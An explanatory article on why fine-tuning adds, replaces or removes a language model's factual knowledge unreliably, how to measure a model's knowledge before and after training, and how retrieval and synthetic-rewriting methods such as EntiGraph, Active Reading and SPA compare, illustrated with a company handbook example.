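# Why fine-tuning does not reliably add or remove a language model's knowledge, and how retrieval-augmented generation is used instead

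## What fine-tuning and retrieval change in a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, which *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) describes as fast becoming the default interface to factual knowledge. A model gets most of its facts from the text its developer trained it on, which stops at some date. Anyone who runs a model will therefore eventually find that it lacks a fact, gives an outdated one, or gives one that it should not contain.

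Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes only the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Developers often advise one another to use RAG for facts and reserve fine-tuning for style and format. Whether that advice is sound depends a good deal on what form facts take inside a model.

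### A handbook with two changes

Suppose a company has trained a model on last year's staff handbook and uses it to answer questions from customers and employees. Last year's edition gave customers 30 days to claim a refund. The new edition gives them 14. The old edition also printed the home address and phone number of an employee who has since left and wants those details deleted. The company may want any of four things:

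1. to add a fact that the model has never met, such as a rule that first appears in the new edition;
2. to replace a fact that it already holds, so that 30 days becomes 14;
3. to remove a fact, here the former employee's details;
4. to confine answers to a source, so that the model answers from the current handbook or gives no answer.

Each of the first three takes one command in a database, but none of them does in a language model. The refund rule poses a further problem, which Davidson and colleagues note applies to factual updates generally, because new information rarely comes with a statement of what it invalidates. The new handbook gives the period as 14 days, but it probably contains nothing to indicate that 30 days is now wrong.

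### How facts get into the weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses numbers called weights to calculate, by multiplication and addition, the probability of each token that could follow a sequence. Leading models now have over a trillion weights, and developers train them on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

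Pre-training is the first and largest stage of that training. At each position in a text the model gives its probabilities for the next token, the training program compares them with the token that actually follows, and it then shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have made that token more probable. The quantity that it tries to reduce, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

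where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, that position adds about 0.69 to the sum. If it gave one in a hundred, the position adds about 4.6.

A model learns facts because they help it predict the next token, although nothing in the formula refers to them. A model that gives "30" a high probability after "customers may claim a refund within" has a lower loss on the old handbook than one that spreads the probability over every number. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that a model comes to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge, for example, only if the distinction helps it predict the next token. Once a fact has helped often enough in training, the model can complete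 a sentence like the one about refunds without being given the document. The facts a model can supply from its weights alone are its stored knowledge.

Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, each the sum of many small adjustments. Ordinary training doesn't record which sentence changed which weight. The weights that make "30" likely after the refund sentence also affect predictions about tax deadlines and cooking times. The model's owner can ask it questions and see its answers, but can't look up or delete a fact as a separate entry.

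### Attention and feed-forward layers

It is possible to be somewhat more exact about where facts sit. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token the model carries a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as a general representation of that token, without regard to its neighbours, and every layer adds something to it:

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

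Here $x^{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and $m^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward part adds. (The literature often calls the feed-forward part an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron.)

Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query from the current token's vector, and a key and a value from each earlier token's vector. The more closely the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer copies into the current token's vector. This lets the model interpret "bank" as the side of a river when "mud" and "fish" appear shortly before it.

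The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a first weight matrix, which responds to particular patterns, suppresses the weak responses, multiplies the rest by a second matrix, and adds the result to the vector. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the usual interpretation, in which the first matrix holds keys, the second holds values, and the output is a weighted sum of the values whose keys matched. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, the feed-forward part adds "in San Francisco" and "designed by Joseph Strauss" to a vector that strongly represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

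Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how the feed-forward and attention parts work together in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". In the early layers, the feed-forward parts add many attributes of the company to the vector at the last token of "Beats Music", whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then passes to the final position. In the upper layers, attention at that position uses the relation to extract the relevant attribute from the subject's vector.

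The popular summary of this work, that feed-forward layers store facts and attention fetches them, is only a fair first approximation. Geva and colleagues also found that attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, often hold subject-attribute pairs in their own weights. The balance also differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the older picture for GPT and LLaMA models, but found that in models built on Alibaba's Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the feed-forward layers did. The models it presents in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, so the balance may be different again in a frontier model.

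A fact does not have its own neuron within a layer either. The leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that a layer represents far more features than it has neurons by letting their directions in the vector space overlap slightly. Beckmann and Queloz explain that one neuron may then help to represent dozens or hundreds of unrelated things, though they add that the hypothesis may be wrong. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) also argues that storing facts in individual neurons, as was previously assumed, would use the layer's storage capacity poorly. The company therefore cannot find the neuron for the former employee's phone number and set it to zero. Any weight that helps to produce the number probably also helps to produce other things that the company wants to keep.

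### What further training changes

Fine-tuning trains an existing model, called the base model, further by updating its weights. Fine-tuning methods differ in which tokens count towards the loss and which weights can change.

Continued pre-training uses plain documents and the same formula as pre-training. The company would feed in the new handbook unchanged, and the model would train on every token, from the refund period to the page headings. Developers use the method widely to put manuals and technical documents into models. According to *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026), its main weakness is that such documents seldom repeat a fact. A well-known fact appears in pre-training data many times and in many wordings, while the refund period may appear in the handbook once.

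Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt and a desired answer. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) sets the two objectives side by side, and the difference is in what the sum runs over:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t \mid u, y_{<t})$$

The prompt $u$ is there for the model to condition on, but only the tokens of the answer $y$ count. *IKnow* (2025) describes the same practice for instruction data in general. If the pair is "How long do I have to claim a refund?" and "14 days", two or three tokens drive the whole adjustment. This makes supervised fine-tuning an efficient way to teach a form of answer, and it also muddies the interpretation of results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, warn that a gain after such training may reflect familiarity with the answer format, or a shortcut, as well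 as new knowledge. (They call continued pre-training "unsupervised fine-tuning", as a number of other researchers do.)

Both formulas reward the model for predicting the tokens in the new data, and neither has a term for outputs it should stop producing. Training on "14" lowers the probability of "30" in that sentence because the probabilities must sum to one. But it doesn't directly train the model for a customer who asks in Spanish or asks whether day 20 is too late. Removing the employee's phone number is harder because there is no correct replacement to train on. Researchers have developed modified training objectives for this purpose, an approach called unlearning.

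The other choice is which weights may move. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. The best-known cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. It keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 16 together hold about 131,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the corrected model initially behaves exactly like the original. For GPT-3, whose weights fill 350 gigabytes, Hu and colleagues reduced the trained part to 35 megabytes.

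LoRA is a way of storing the change, and it works with either kind of training data. Thinking Machines reports that it matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when the data exceed the capacity of the adapter (the pair $A$ and $B$). A single handbook should be well within that limit. The choice of layers also matters. Hu and colleagues applied their adapters only to attention matrices, while Thinking Machines advises applying them to every layer, especially the feed-forward ones.

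Because $W_0$ stays fixed, removing the adapter restores the old model, including the 30-day figure and the former employee's phone number. Even after the company merges the adapter into the weights, anyone with a copy of $BA$ can subtract it. The company can therefore undo a bad update, but the phone number it wanted to delete remains recoverable.

### What retrieval changes

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a customer asks about refunds, a search step finds the relevant handbook page, the software adds it to the question, and the model predicts its answer with "14 days" already in the preceding text. Once the company replaces the page, the software supplies the new rule with the next question. Yang and colleagues call knowledge supplied this way non-parametric, and knowledge stored in the weights, or parameters, parametric. The two can conflict. A model that learned the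 old handbook still has the 30-day rule in its weights when the retrieved page gives 14 days. Similarly, deleting the employee's page from the document store does not affect the copy in the weights.

### The claim in its strong and weak forms

Some critics of fine-tuning for facts claim that it cannot add, replace or remove knowledge, while others claim only that it does so unreliably. A participant in *Fine-tuning myths / OpenAI documentation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, makes the stronger claim, writing "Fine-tuning is not knowledge." The poster cites OpenAI's guidance, but that guidance is milder. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Ted Sanders of OpenAI makes the weaker claim, calling fine-tuning "less reliable for factual recall" and better suited to teaching tasks and styles.

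Sanders compares fine-tuning to studying for an exam a week away, and putting text in the prompt to taking the exam with open notes. Albon's *Fine Tuning Vs. Training* quotes more of the passage. The comparison is good, but it omits that a model can misread the text in its prompt, or ignore it and answer from what it learned in training.

OpenAI's other guidance offers limited help in choosing between the versions. *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* treats prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning as ways to solve different problems, whereas many guides present them as successive steps. *Model optimization* now carries a notice that its fine-tuning workflows are moving into legacy documentation. The notice is some evidence of where OpenAI's product is going, but it shows little about what further training can do to a model.

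An obvious objection to the strong version of the claim, which Sanders concedes in passing, is that the model got all its other knowledge from training. Continued pre-training applies the same formula to the same weights. If that procedure taught the model that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, it is hard to see why it couldn't also teach the model that the refund period is 14 days, given enough text in enough different wordings. For adding facts, then, the open questions are how much text it takes and how the training affects the rest of the model.

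The objection is much weaker for removal. Pre-training has no deletion step, so its success is not evidence that training can remove one chosen fact without affecting related ones. Replacement is somewhere in between, because the model must learn a new fact and stop producing the old one. The strong version could therefore be false for one task and nearly true for another. A single well-tested success at a task would refute it for that task. The weak version is a claim about rates, so testing it requires counting results over many facts and many ways of asking for each.

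## Testing what a model knows before changing it

If the company fine-tunes its model on the new handbook, asks for the refund period and gets "14 days", the training may have worked, but the model might have given the same answer before because 14 days is a common refund period. Similarly, if the model can't give the former employee's phone number after a deletion attempt, that is evidence of success only if it could give the number before. In both cases, the company needs to test the base model before changing it and repeat the test afterward.

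A model's score before fine-tuning can be surprisingly high. For *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues wrote 910 four-option questions about US events from August to November 2023, after the tested models' training data ended. Guessing would score about 25%, but Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 48.1% before any fine-tuning and 50.4% after training on the relevant Wikipedia text. The training added 2.3 percentage points, but without the earlier score it would seem to have doubled the model's score from chance.

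### Sorting facts with SliCK

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a method for measuring what a model knows before fine-tuning. It uses closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its weights with no document in the prompt. They tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata entries.

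A model's answer varies with the wording of the prompt and with chance, so SliCK collects 170 answers to each question:

1. Write ten prompts, each with four solved examples ahead of the question. If the question asks for a capital, so do the examples, which the procedure picks at random.
2. For each prompt, take one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (temperature 0).
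3. For each prompt, draw 16 more answers at temperature 0.5, a setting that sometimes lets less probable tokens through.
4. Compare every answer with the reference answer and count exact matches.

The measure $P_{\text{Correct}}$ is the model's chance of answering correctly, which the procedure estimates as a fraction:

$$P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T) \approx \frac{\text{answers that match } a}{\text{answers drawn at temperature } T}$$

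Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the reference answer, $M$ the model and $T$ the temperature. The ten greedy answers give one estimate and the 160 sampled answers give another. Together they put each question in one of four classes:

| Class | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not needed | 23% |
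| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

One of the MaybeKnown questions is "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The district is in Belize and its capital is Punta Gorda, but some of the greedy answers were Belmopan, the national capital. Suppose three of the ten greedy answers and 52 of the 160 sampled answers were Punta Gorda. The greedy estimate would be 3/10 = 0.3 and the sampled estimate 52/160 = 0.325. The question would be MaybeKnown because the greedy estimate is between 0 and 1. If none of the greedy answers and five of the sampled answers were correct (5/160, or about 0.03), it would be WeaklyKnown. It would be Unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong.

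Gekhman and colleagues checked the Unknown class and found it largely reliable. They fine-tuned the model on questions that shared no subjects or answers with the test set, so the training could not have taught it the test answers. Accuracy on the Unknown test questions never rose above 3.2%. The class was less reliable when they used fewer than ten prompts, or when they replaced the procedure with a simpler one that shows the model the right answer and asks whether it is true. Exact matching caused some errors, but not many. Of 100 answers that it marked wrong, 90 were wrong, and the rest were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference.

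SliCK works less well when the answer is easy to guess. It treats a single correct answer as a sign that the model has some association with the fact. That is reasonable for the name of someone's child, but much less so for a refund period. A model that was never trained on the handbook will probably produce "14 days" at least once in 160 samples, and SliCK will then class the rule as WeaklyKnown. Something similar may have happened in EntityQuestions. SliCK classed about 53% of the training questions asking where someone was born as Unknown, compared with 5% of those asking which country a place is in. Models may have learned the country facts better, but countries are also easier to guess because there are far fewer of them than towns.

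An "Unknown" result also doesn't prove that the weights lack the fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models, and trained a simple classifier to judge candidate answers from the model's internal vectors. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This hardly matters when adding facts, since a customer can't use a fact that the model never outputs, but it matters a good deal when removing the phone number, which someone might find another way to extract.

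### Three groups of questions

Once a baseline exists, researchers can separate effects that a single score would mix together. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, sorted EntityQuestions with a variant of SliCK that used 20 runs of three examples each. They kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions and divided them into three groups:

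| Base model's knowledge | In the training data? | What accuracy after training measures |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Whether the model has learned the task, here giving answers in the expected form |
| Unknown | Yes | Whether it has learned new facts |
| Known | No | Whether it has kept the facts it had |

The training data held 8,000 known questions and 8,000 unknown ones. If a run taught the model the answer format but no facts, it would score close to 100% on the known half and close to zero on the unknown half. The combined score of about 50% would look like partial learning of everything. Researchers use the held-out group to detect whether training on new facts has led a model to give false answers to questions it used to get right.

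The split has limits for a company that wants to copy it. Kaplan and colleagues chose isolated facts, so learning one should give the model no good reason to answer differently about another, but the rules in a handbook are connected. If the refund period changes, the answer to a held-out question about late refunds should change too, so a drop on that question is not a sign of damage. The split also leaves out unknown facts that are kept out of training. A company should add some, because they show how often the model guesses correctly.

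### Recalling a fact and recognising it

All of these tests require recall, which means producing the answer ("What is the refund period?"). Recognition means judging whether a proposed answer is right ("Is the refund period 14 days?"). In May 2026, Davidson and colleagues published an experiment on how recall and recognition, which they call generation and verification, develop during training.

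They invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, so that no model could have met them before. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and fine-tuned models from four open families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama), at two sizes each, on those sentences alone. Then they asked each model to name the cure, to judge the true cure and to judge a false one. The false candidates are necessary because a model that says "yes" to everything gets every true statement right. If a share $\alpha$ of the proposed answers is false, the score for useful recognition is

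$$U'_V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{true}) + \alpha\,P(\text{no} \mid \text{false}) - \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$$

where the last term is what a model would get by always giving the more common verdict.

Models in every family learned to recognize the facts before they could recall them. For part of training, they could judge the facts well above chance but produce almost none of them, and the training loss did not reveal this. The smaller Phi model's recall never caught up with its recognition. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher. When they instead trained on sentences with a changed answer, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A company that fine-tuned a model on its new refund rule might therefore have a model that answers "14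 days" when asked, but also agrees with a customer who says it is 30.

The gap also appears in larger models and with real facts. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When given a score to judge, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If two people give it different scores for the same game and one of them is right, multiplying those rates gives a 70% chance that it accepts only the correct score and about a 10% chance that it accepts both.

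Frontier models also store much more than they readily recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. By this generous test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. The models did worse on reversed questions, which give the usual answer and ask for the subject. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder when the models had four options to choose from, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

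Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This suggests that wording matters little when testing facts from Wikipedia, but it is weak evidence about a rule the company has just taught the model from a single page.

Calderon and colleagues found that when models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they stored but couldn't recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning brings out single-step facts that are otherwise effectively unreachable, although a false statement in the reasoning makes a false final answer more likely. Davidson and colleagues, however, saw little change in recall when they raised the reasoning effort. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from having the model reason at all, and additional reasoning adds little. A company that tests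 the base model with reasoning off and the fine-tuned model with reasoning on could mistake the effect of reasoning for the effect of training.

### What multiple-choice tests hide

A multiple-choice test is an imprecise measure of recognition. A model that can rule out two of four options will get about half the questions right by guessing between the other two, without knowing any of the answers. The usual correction for guessing assumes that the model either knows the answer or picks at random from all the options. Applied to Mistral's 48.1%, it gives (0.481 − 0.25) / 0.75, which implies that the model knew about 31% of the answers to questions about events after its training data ended. Ovadia and colleagues attribute part of the high score to reasoning and earlier knowledge, but under their definition any score above chance counts as knowledge.

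The options in a multiple-choice test can give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test with four options (chance is 25%), and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten (chance is 10%). GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and they seem to have made the right ones easier to spot. The small model scored 61% on a version of MMLU that a language model wrote entirely from documents. A company that asks a chatbot to turn its handbook into a quiz is likely to get a similar test.

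These figures show how much a model can exploit when trained to do so, and an ordinary model may exploit less. But there is now little reason to risk using multiple-choice questions. Chandak and colleagues recommend asking for a free-form answer and having a second model check whether it matches a reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, a matcher with only 1.7 billion weights agreed almost perfectly with the true grades (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while multiple-choice grading scored 0.26.

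### A test set for the handbook

The company should write its test before it trains anything, and keep the test questions out of the training data. For the refund rule, the questions might look like this, with the company's name added to each:

| Form | Question | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | How long do customers have to claim a refund? | 30 days | 14 days |
| Reworded | I've changed my mind about a jacket. When is it too late to get my money back? | After 30 days | After 14 days |
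| Reversed | What can customers no longer claim once 14 days have passed? | No such rule | A refund |
| Recognition | Is the refund period 14 days? Is it 30 days? (asked separately) | No; yes | Yes; no |
| Two-step | I bought a lamp on 3 March. What is the last day I can claim a refund? | 2 April | 17 March |

The two-step question matters because customers seldom ask for a rule in the handbook's words. Calderon et al. and Davidson et al. tested only single-step facts, so their results don't show whether a model that can state the refund period can also apply it. Asking for a date works better than asking whether day 20 is too late, because a model can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time. Recording both answers lets the company distinguish a model that still uses the old rule from one that is wrong for another reason.

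The test needs similar questions about each kind of fact the company cares about: new rules, changed rules, details it wants removed, and rules and general knowledge that should stay the same. It also needs questions about a few plausible rules that appear in no edition of the handbook, to measure guessing. For the former employee, the reversed question gives the phone number and asks whose it is. The model is unlikely to guess correctly about the employee, so even one correct answer in a hundred would show that the number is still in the model.

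SliCK's 170 answers per question are probably more than a company needs. Calderon and colleagues used eight, and testing a frontier model on all their facts cost about $500. If the company asked the table's six questions about each of 200 facts and collected eight answers to each question, it would have 9,600 answers with reasoning off and another 9,600 with it on. It should save the answers with the exact prompts and settings, and repeat the test after training.

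## Adding new facts by fine-tuning

Suppose the new handbook says that the company will repair electrical goods free of charge for 26 months after purchase. No earlier edition mentions repairs, so the model has learned no old rule that contradicts this one. With enough passes over the handbook, continued pre-training will get the model to complete "The company repairs electrical goods free of charge for" with "26 months". But the same model may still give a wrong answer when a customer asks how long free repairs last.

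### Why a memorized sentence may not answer a question

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this problem with 100,000 invented people. A six-sentence biography of each person gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies and fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. Then they asked it about the other half. The model had already learned how to answer such questions, so a failure meant that it couldn't retrieve the facts in the biographies.

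When each person had one biography, the model predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but answered only 9.7% of the questions. A model more than five times as large, trained on the text 1,350 times over, did no better. Varying the text made far more difference:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
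| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five in different words, facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal vectors at successive points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the earlier text, including the birth date and university, but a question supplies only the person's name. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could identify nearly every fact as soon as the name had appeared.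 This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which early layers add a subject's attributes to the vector at the subject's name.

Two other changes to the training data helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in the biography training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the rest, even with only one biography per person. Including several varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one.

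These models were trained almost entirely on biographies, so the result may not apply to commercial models. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses the biographies, cites earlier evidence that small models trained on them store and use knowledge much as large ones do. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) took ordinary pre-trained Llama and Gemma models and trained them further on documents about invented events, written in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. They also trained models on structured fact sheets about the same events. The models memorized the fact sheets fastest but gained least from them when answering questions.

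That comparison is imperfect. There were far fewer fact sheets, so the models trained on each one more times. Scores also rose on questions about events that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had left out of training, so some of the gain came from the documents' style rather than their facts. The result should still concern the company, because a handbook resembles a fact sheet much more than a collection of news articles.

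### The reversal curse

Rewording a sentence does not help a model answer the reverse question. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and named this the reversal curse. They used invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". A model trained on sentences that began with the name could not supply the name when given the description. This may be because the training formula makes the film title more probable after the name, but does not directly make the name more probable after the title.

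Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts with placing the same facts in its prompt. On the celebrity data, the fine-tuned model scored close to zero at choosing the right name from four, which is worse than guessing, because it always chose names that had come at the end of training sentences. With the whole dataset in its prompt instead, Gemini got nearly every question right.

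Lampinen and colleagues then wrote datasets in nonsense words, so that the model couldn't already know the facts. Some tested reversals, such as whether the model could infer from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. Others required the model to combine "all troff are glon" with "all glon are yomp" to conclude that all troff are yomp. The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents. Putting the facts in the prompt worked better overall than fine-tuning, but the advantage was smaller for the nonsense reversals than for the celebrities, and minimal when the model had to infer everything about a category from one fact about its parent category.

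Fine-tuning alone also beat chance on reversals in the largest dataset, where other facts supported the same answer. For example, a statement that eagles have wings is some evidence that they are birds. Something similar may explain why GPT-5 did only moderately worse on Calderon and colleagues' reversed questions, since its training text presumably states well-known facts in many ways.

The comparison also suggests a fix. A model that can draw an inference from facts in its prompt can write that inference down, and the developer can add it to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the full training set and asked what followed from each document in combination with the others. Fine-tuning on the original and added text did about as well as putting the facts in the prompt on the celebrity questions, and often did better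 on the largest dataset. Evidently, the model could store the reversed facts in its weights when the training text stated them explicitly.

### Rewriting a small collection of documents

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, had already applied a similar idea to a whole collection: 265 articles and short books, with 1.3 million tokens between them. Their method, EntiGraph, has three steps:

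1. Give a language model one document and ask it to list the important people, places, concepts and other entities.
2. For pairs and groups of three entities, give it the document again and ask how those entities are related in it.
3. Run continued pre-training on the answers, mixed with some ordinary web text to protect the model's other abilities.

The generated text is varied because even one document contains many combinations of entities. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times the length of the original books. After training on this text, Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, correctly answered 56.2% of 4,609 four-option questions without access to the books, up from 39.5% before. GPT-4 scored 51.3%. Training on the original books made Llama's score slightly worse, and training on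 paraphrases of them improved it much more slowly than training on EntiGraph's text did.

It seems odd that rewriting helps, since EntiGraph is supposed to add no facts of its own. The explanation that Yang, Band and colleagues offer is that a model memorizes the relations a text states but does not derive the others. One chapter of the handbook may list toasters as electrical goods, while another gives electrical goods 26 months of free repairs. A model trained on both chapters may not learn that toasters get 26 months. EntiGraph writes the sentence that connects them. In a simplified mathematical model of the process, the share of relations known after $t$ rounds of writing is roughly

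$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_{k}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of relations that the documents state outright, and $C$ is approximately the additional share that can be deduced from them. Of the deducible relations, a fraction $\mu(k)$ has a chance $a_k$ of turning up in each round. Relations that lie on many chains of reasoning turn up early and the others late, so accuracy rises quickly, then more slowly, and then levels off. If the documents state 10% of the relations and another 40% can be deduced from those, rewriting cannot raise the model's accuracy above about 50%. The formula fits the measured scores closely, but a sum of this kind can fit many rising curves.

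Yang, Band and colleagues report that EntiGraph provides 80% of the improvement that retrieval does. EntiGraph raised Llama's score by 16.7 percentage points, while retrieval raised it by 20.9, to 60.4%, without EntiGraph training. But retrieval was a weak baseline here, because the model still got four in ten questions wrong even though the search step found the right document for 99.6% of them. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the document in its prompt. It is more useful for a company to know that the two methods work together, since the EntiGraph model scored 62.6% with retrieval.

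EntiGraph rewrites every document in the same way. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduces Active Reading, in which the model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as a timeline for a historical article or an analogy for a difficult concept. The model then applies each suggestion to the document separately. In one version, the prompt also includes a description of the coming test and an instruction to come up with possible questions from it first.

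Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words with each of several methods, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results, and tested it on closed-book questions with free-form answers. The tests included SimpleWikiQA, a set of 3,449 obscure trivia questions with answers in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings.

| What the model trained on | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
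|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, test not described | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test described | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| Nothing further, but with the documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On the trivia questions, training did as well as giving the same model the right documents. On FinanceBench it did much worse than giving the model the documents, and Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to questions that require reasoning as well as recall. Llama's pre-training data almost certainly included the Wikipedia pages behind the trivia questions, so Active Reading may have made some stored facts easier to recall instead of adding them.

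The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than Active Reading's text did, but the model learned less from them. Lin and colleagues therefore suspect that variety in the text matters more than coverage, which fits the biography experiments.

When they added 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia documents to the training set, scores dropped substantially. Scores recovered when they made each training step change the weights about 30 times as much and mixed in far more ordinary pre-training text. It is still unclear why ordinary text helps a model learn particular facts. They then rewrote all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens from 6 million articles. The resulting 8-billion-weight model still correctly answered only 23.5% of SimpleQA, the full set of trivia questions. That was up from 7.3% and close to the 24.9% scored by DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion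 weights.

### Seven fixed prompts

A simpler method may be enough for a company. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately simple one that repeats seven fixed prompts. In response to these, a model explains the key concepts in a passage, draws a mind map, works out implications, writes probing questions with answers, invents a case study, writes a discussion between two readers, and explains the passage as a teacher would.

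Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the prompts to write 3,200 texts for each of 200 Wikipedia passages, about 120 million tokens in all, or 4,000 times the original length. It was then trained on these texts, and its closed-book accuracy on 974 questions rose from 31.3% to 91.3%. Before this training, the model scored 91.4% when it had the passages in its prompt.

SPA also beat EntiGraph on EntiGraph's own collection of books, but only by 57.0% to 56.2%. SPA's text came from a model about 50 times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, which probably matters more to a company than the extra 0.8 points.

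The simpler baselines also did surprisingly well. Plain paraphrasing reached 86.9% on the Wikipedia questions with 120 million tokens, so the poor results with paraphrases in earlier work may be partly due to how much text the researchers generated and what they asked about. Paraphrasing probably works better for these questions, whose answers are phrases in the passages, than for questions about a whole book. The gains from more text were also limited, since SPA had already reached 87.7% with 22 million tokens and more than five times as much text added only 3.6 points.

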